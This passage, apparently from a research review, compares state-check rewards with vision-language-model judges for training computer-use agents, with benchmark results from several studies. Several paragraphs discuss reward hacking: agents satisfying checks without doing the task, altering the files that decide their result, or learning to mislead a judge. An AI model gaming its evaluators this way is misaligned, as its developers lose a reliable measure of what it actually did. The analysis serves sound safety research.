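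Developers can also measure success by checking the state of the machine, which doesn't depend on the judge's reading of the record. During training, they can run a state check or a live judge on a sample of attempts and see whether its results diverge from the reward, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. An evaluator that reads stored data is less likely to share the judge's errors than a second model reading the same screenshots. The experiments with code show that such an evaluator also needs protection, particularly if the agent can change the files or programs that determine its result.

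Using the trusted evaluator for some of the rewards is harder than using it to monitor them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which reports the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, alternated a faulty checker with a correct one. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the correct checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing collapse required it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded. The trusted evaluator then decides half of the rewards, so most of the work the judge was supposed to save remains.

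## Training experiments with computer-use agents

Researchers have trained computer-use agents on state checks and on VLM verdicts, and both kinds of reward have raised benchmark scores. It is harder to tell which works better, because each of the main studies uses one kind of reward, with its own models, tasks and training methods.

### Training on generated checks

Wang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (35 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (397 billion), on 10,858 tasks from CUA-Gym, whose checks were written by language models. In a supervised warm-up, the models learned to imitate 3,578 successful attempts at the tasks by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, using the state checks as the reward.

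| Model | OSWorld-Verified, original model | OSWorld-Verified, trained | WebArena, original model | WebArena, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| 397B | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

These gains include the effect of the warm-up, but the warm-up alone does not explain the smaller model's gain. That model scored about 53% after the warm-up, slightly less than before it, and reinforcement learning then added about nine points. The warm-up may still have helped by giving the model enough early successes to learn from.

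The gains on OSWorld-Verified are probably not due to the choice of test tasks. With about 360 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores is roughly 3.5 points, and the gains are two and three times as large. But Wang and colleagues ran their largest experiments with a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The 35B model was also trained on sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, each time from the same warmed-up checkpoint and with the same settings. The largest set produced the highest peak score, and scores had not levelled off when training ended. With the two smaller sets, scores levelled off closer to where they started. More tasks therefore seem to help, but three runs are too few to establish by how much.

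Wang and colleagues saw none of the collapses reported in other reinforcement learning experiments in any of the three runs. The test score rose along with the reward, which is evidence against crude reward hacking. It is weaker evidence against subtle reward hacking, because the test, OSWorld-Verified, also scores agents with code that reads the final state. CUA-Gym uses the same task format so that its tasks can serve as OSWorld tasks. An agent that learned to satisfy a check without doing the task might therefore pass similar checks in the test.

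Training also changed how the 35B model worked. It issued about one command per turn at first and 1.4 to 1.9 by the end, and its attempts became 33–45% shorter. For example, it learned to open a menu, choose "Export" and pick a format without looking at the screen in between. No check rewarded speed directly. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the turn limit, since an attempt that runs out of turns usually earns less.

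### A reward for every action

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trained agents on state checks, but people collected the tasks and their evaluation functions. If an attempt passes the check at the end, every correctly formatted action in it earns a reward of 1. All other actions earn 0.

The training program then compares each action's reward with the rewards of all actions from every attempt at the same task. Suppose one attempt moves Dana's meeting in five actions and another fails after fifteen. The mean reward is 0.25, so each action in the successful attempt gets +1.73 and each action in the failed one gets −0.58. If the success had taken fifteen actions and the failure five, the values would be +0.58 and −1.73. Each action in the short success thus gets three times as much credit as each action in the long one. Within an attempt, a useless click gets as much credit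 as a decisive one, because the check covers only the outcome.

Lai and colleagues measured the score of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on OSWorld after each stage of training:

| Stage | OSWorld score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2% |
| Imitation of successful attempts by other models | 31.9% |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 42.0% |
| Imitation of its own earlier successes | 41.5% |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 45.8% |

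The first round of reinforcement learning stalled after a few hundred steps. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had fallen, so its attempts at a task were too alike to provide much new information. Training the policy to imitate successes from different points in that round made its choices more varied again without improving its score, and a second round of reinforcement learning then made further progress. The researchers attribute the stall to lack of exploration rather than to wrong verdicts, so a state check doesn't guarantee steady training.

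The best ComputerRL agent, based on the 9-billion-parameter model GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, scored 48.9% on OSWorld and 48.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Part of that performance comes from the interface, which lets the agent call functions written for each application as well as click and type. Giving GPT-4o the same functions raised its score from 11.2% to 26.2% without further training. The 13.9-point rise from 31.9% to 45.8% better measures what the later training added, though it includes the second imitation stage.

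### What ZeroGUI measured

Wang and colleagues justify their use of state checks partly by arguing that errors from VLM judges destabilise training. They cite an experiment in *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) as confirmation, but that experiment compared the final scores of agents trained with different judges, not the stability of their training.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o invent tasks from desktop screenshots, with OSWorld tasks as examples, and had Qwen2.5-VL-32B judge the attempts. To compare judge designs, they measured each design's precision and recall on a sample of attempts they had labelled by hand, and trained a separate agent on each design's verdicts. They tested the agents on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the mail program Thunderbird and the media player VLC.

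| What the judge received | Precision | Recall | Agent's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's written responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, with several votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Agents trained with more precise judges performed better, even though those judges had lower recall. Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They suggest that an agent learns what to do from an accepted attempt, but only something to avoid from a rejected one.

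The 3.2 points between the best and worst judge amount to only two or three tasks, since these three applications account for about a fifth of OSWorld's tasks. Yang and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores. When they repeatedly tested the same agents on the whole benchmark, where random variation should be smaller, the scores had standard deviations of about one point.

If the ranking is real, random errors may not explain it. If the agent succeeded in 20% of the labelled attempts, the published precision and recall imply a J (recall minus the false-positive rate) of 0.51 for the judge that read the agent's responses, 0.48 for the judge with screenshots alone and 0.43 for the one with votes. With random errors, a higher J should mean faster learning, but the agents' scores are in the opposite order. This may be because the first judge's errors depended on what the agent wrote,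 so training could reinforce responses that misled it. However, if the agent succeeded in more than about 28% of the attempts, that judge would have the lowest J, and random errors could explain its poor result.

Yang and colleagues directly tested stability only by comparing two formulas for the term that keeps the policy near a reference model. One formula gave smoother training and a score of 27.2%, compared with 26.1% for the other. This comparison provides no evidence about false positives.

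The runs were also too short to rule out a later collapse. The main run made one pass through 725 generated tasks, with 64 attempts per task and one update for every 16,384 actions. If training attempts were limited to 15 actions, as in the test, the run had at most about 42 updates. In the mathematics experiments, failures appeared after 170 to 450 steps, although the amount of data per step was different.

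In the main results, training on the generated tasks alone only raised the OSWorld score of UI-TARS-7B, a model trained to operate software, from 17.7% to 18.2%. The published gain, to 20.2%, also required training on the test tasks themselves, with the VLM judge assessing the agent's attempts. The agent never received the official answers.

Despite the small overall gain, the agent became worse at recognising impossible tasks. The published averages imply that UI-TARS-7B correctly recognised OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks about 90% of the time before training, 58% after training on the generated tasks and 70% after both stages. Its success on possible tasks rose from 11.3% to 14.7% and then to 15.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. The judge may know too little about particular programs to recognise an impossible task, and false positives may have made the agent overconfident.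 They had already added impossible tasks to the training set to reduce the problem.

### Why a correction might raise scores

Sumyk and Kosovan obtained larger gains with a weaker judge. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, received only the instruction and the last screenshot. They trained UI-TARS with PPO on 5,040 of their own tasks and on tasks from three other datasets. The 5,040 tasks covered 42 applications on each of three operating systems. They used another 2,520 tasks to estimate the judge's error rates.

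They compared using raw verdicts as rewards with using rewards corrected for those error rates. For each kind of reward, they trained one model for all three systems and a separate model for each system.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One model, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
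| Separate models, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate models, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The separate models trained with corrected rewards beat the untrained agent by 12.6 points on average, but raw verdicts account for 7.5 of those points. On OSWorld, the paper's results show gains of 10.2 and 13.5 points with raw verdicts, although it concludes that they slightly reduced performance there. Even a small judge that sees one screenshot can therefore provide a useful reward, at least in runs of this length.

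The correction added the other 5.1 points, which is hard to explain. For a model trained on one operating system, the correction subtracts the same false-positive rate from every verdict and divides the result by the same value of J. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change makes no difference to policy-gradient methods on average, though it can affect stability in practice.

When one model is trained on all three systems, the correction also changes how much an accepted attempt on Windows counts compared with one on Linux, because each system has its own error rates. The theory therefore predicts a larger benefit for the shared model, but the correction added only 1.6 points.

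Several practical effects could produce a difference in the separate models. Dividing by J spreads the rewards further apart, which can act like a higher learning rate if the software doesn't rescale them. Subtracting the false-positive rate gives rejected attempts a negative reward instead of 0. PPO's second model, which predicts rewards, should learn to account for this, but early in training the negative reward may push the agent away from rejected attempts more strongly.

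Discounting is another possibility. Sumyk and Kosovan multiply the final reward by γ^T, where γ is a discount factor below 1 and T is the number of steps. This leaves a raw reward of 0 unchanged but shrinks a negative reward towards 0 as the attempt gets longer. If attempts vary in length, the correction therefore penalizes long failures less than short ones, which could encourage the agent to keep trying.

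Chance may also explain some of the gains, since the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. Windows Agent Arena has just over 150 tasks, so the correction's largest gain, 8.5 points, is about 13 tasks. On OSWorld, its gain of 1.4 points is about five tasks. It would help to repeat every run with several seeds and add a control that multiplies the raw verdicts by 1/J without subtracting anything. If the control produced the same gain, better estimates of the judge's errors would not explain the improvement.

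### Judging each step

A verdict at the end of an attempt can't show which actions were mistakes, so *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge each action. The agent first attempts tasks on live websites. For each screen it reached, it then proposes several possible actions, and the judge marks each one as useful or not. The agent doesn't carry out these actions, so the judge has to predict their effect from a screenshot marked where the agent would click.

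Both baselines used final verdicts only to select successful attempts. One imitated those attempts. The other used reinforcement learning and rewarded an action if it matched the one in a successful attempt. Neither used the verdict itself as the reward, so the study doesn't show whether judging each step works better than judging the outcome. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B on the *WebVoyager* benchmark.

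| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Imitation of successful attempts | 29.7% |
| Reward for matching a successful attempt | 34.7% |
| VLM judge for each step, successful attempts only | 36.6% |
| VLM judge for each step, failed attempts included | 42.4% |

When both methods used the same screens from successful attempts, the judge's advantage over matching was only about two points. The gain was larger with the full method, which can also learn from screens in failed attempts, where there is no correct action to match. On another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the matching reward scored slightly higher for this model, at 29.9% compared with 28.8%.

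The judge's leniency made little difference to the agents' scores. Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70% of the proposed actions and GPT-5-mini about half, but agents trained with them on successful attempts scored 36.6% and 36.8%, respectively. This fits the theory, because the training method compares actions within a group, so the judge's errors matter mainly when it rates a wrong action above a right one.

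GPT-5 assigned all of these test scores based on the record and screenshots of each attempt. If it makes some of the same errors as the judge used in training, an agent could learn to score higher with both judges without completing more tasks.

### Training the judge with the agent

A fixed judge can become less reliable as the agent changes. *Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* describes how to train both together. The judge learns to prefer the action from a trusted demonstration to the one the agent proposes at the same point in a task. The agent then trains on the judge's scores, and the process repeats with the agent's new behaviour.

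The judge scores each step, and the reward for the whole attempt is the lowest score or a smoothed version of it. If the agent edits Dana's meeting correctly but stops without pressing Save, a low score for stopping should lower the reward for the whole attempt, however convincing the closing message is. The method is weaker when there are several good ways to do a task. If the demonstration shows the meeting being dragged and the agent opens the editing form instead, the judge may learn to treat the form as a mistake.

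The paper claims the highest precision yet for a judge on AgentRewardBench, the set of attempts at web tasks labelled by experts. It describes the trained 7-billion-parameter agent only as "competitive" on ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro and Mind2Web. The two ScreenSpot tests measure whether a model can find the right element on a screen, and Mind2Web compares its actions with recorded demonstrations. None of these tests measures whether the agent completes more tasks in working software.

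### Wider coverage or more reliable checks

Gym-Anything uses a VLM judge with a checklist, which allows it to cover more software but introduces the judge's errors. According to Wang and colleagues, it has 7,277 tasks across 193 environments, or about 38 per environment, compared with about 292 in CUA-Gym. They compare the sizes of the two collections, but not how much an agent learns from each.

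Wang and colleagues tested whether training on a wider variety of CUA-Gym environments helps. They used imitation because repeating the reinforcement learning would have cost too much, training the 35B model on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that got full marks from the state checks. Spreading 3,000 attempts over 80 environments instead of 10 gave a modest improvement. Doubling the attempts to 6,000 across the same 80 environments helped considerably more.

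They conclude that more attempts can't replace a wider range of environments. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because no model was trained on 6,000 attempts in 10 environments. It suggests that variety helps, but it doesn't show whether the extra variety in Gym-Anything would make up for less reliable verdicts.

Researchers could test the two rewards directly on CUA-Gym's tasks by training two agents from the same warmed-up checkpoint, one rewarded by state checks and the other by a VLM judge, with the same tasks and number of attempts. They would need several seeds per reward to separate the effect of the reward from chance. Wang and colleagues used a VLM judge to score trial attempts when they filtered the tasks, but their published comparisons include no agent trained on its verdicts.

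### Gains and how they were tested

The table leaves out ZeroGUI's second stage because the agent trained on the test tasks in that stage. For the other studies, the table gives results on benchmarks separate from the training tasks.

| Reward | Training tasks | Model | Independent test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten state checks, applied to each action | Part of a hand-collected set | Qwen2.5-14B | OSWorld | 31.9% (after imitation) | 45.8% | 13.9 |
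| Generated state checks | 10,858 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% | 7.6 |
| Generated state checks | 10,858 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% | 10.4 |
| VLM judge, all screenshots, unanimous votes | 725 | UI-TARS-7B | OSWorld | 17.7% | 18.2% | 0.5 |
| VLM judge, last screenshot, raw verdicts | 5,040 and three other datasets | UI-TARS | OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 13.5 |
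| The same judge, corrected rewards | 5,040 and three other datasets | UI-TARS | OSWorld | 28.3% | 43.2% | 14.9 |
| VLM judge for each step | 256 in each of 10 rounds | Qwen3-VL-8B | Mind2Web-Live, scored by GPT-5 | 20.8% | 30.6% | 9.8 |

These gains can't be used to rank the rewards, because a strong model has fewer easy tasks left to learn and the amount of training differed greatly between studies. The two studies that used UI-TARS and a VLM judge's final verdicts reported gains of 0.5 and 13.5 points, so the choice of a VLM judge doesn't determine the result by itself.

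Every OSWorld score in the table depends on state checks, which may favour agents trained with similar checks. Such an agent can learn to save its work in the expected place or write a formula in the expected form. If the test has the same requirements, the agent's score rises even if its work is otherwise no better than before. Training with a VLM judge is less likely to teach these habits.

In their audit, Dong and colleagues found that 14% of the sampled OSWorld-Verified failures were valid solutions, which gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. The original 35B model failed 45.5% of the tasks, so at the same rate the checks would have rejected valid solutions on about 6.4% of all tasks. If the model learned the expected form for all of these, that could account for most of its 7.6-point gain. For the 397B model, the same calculation gives 5.3 of 10.4 points. The audit was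 small and covered other agents, and no agent is likely to correct all such failures, so the real effect is probably much smaller.

This objection applies less to the WebArena results, because CUA-Gym did not use WebArena's websites. The gains there were smaller, at 3.7 and 2.0 points. But WebArena's rules rejected almost half of the successful attempts in AgentRewardBench, so they may also miss some of the improvement. People could measure the true gain by labelling attempts from before and after training without knowing which were which.
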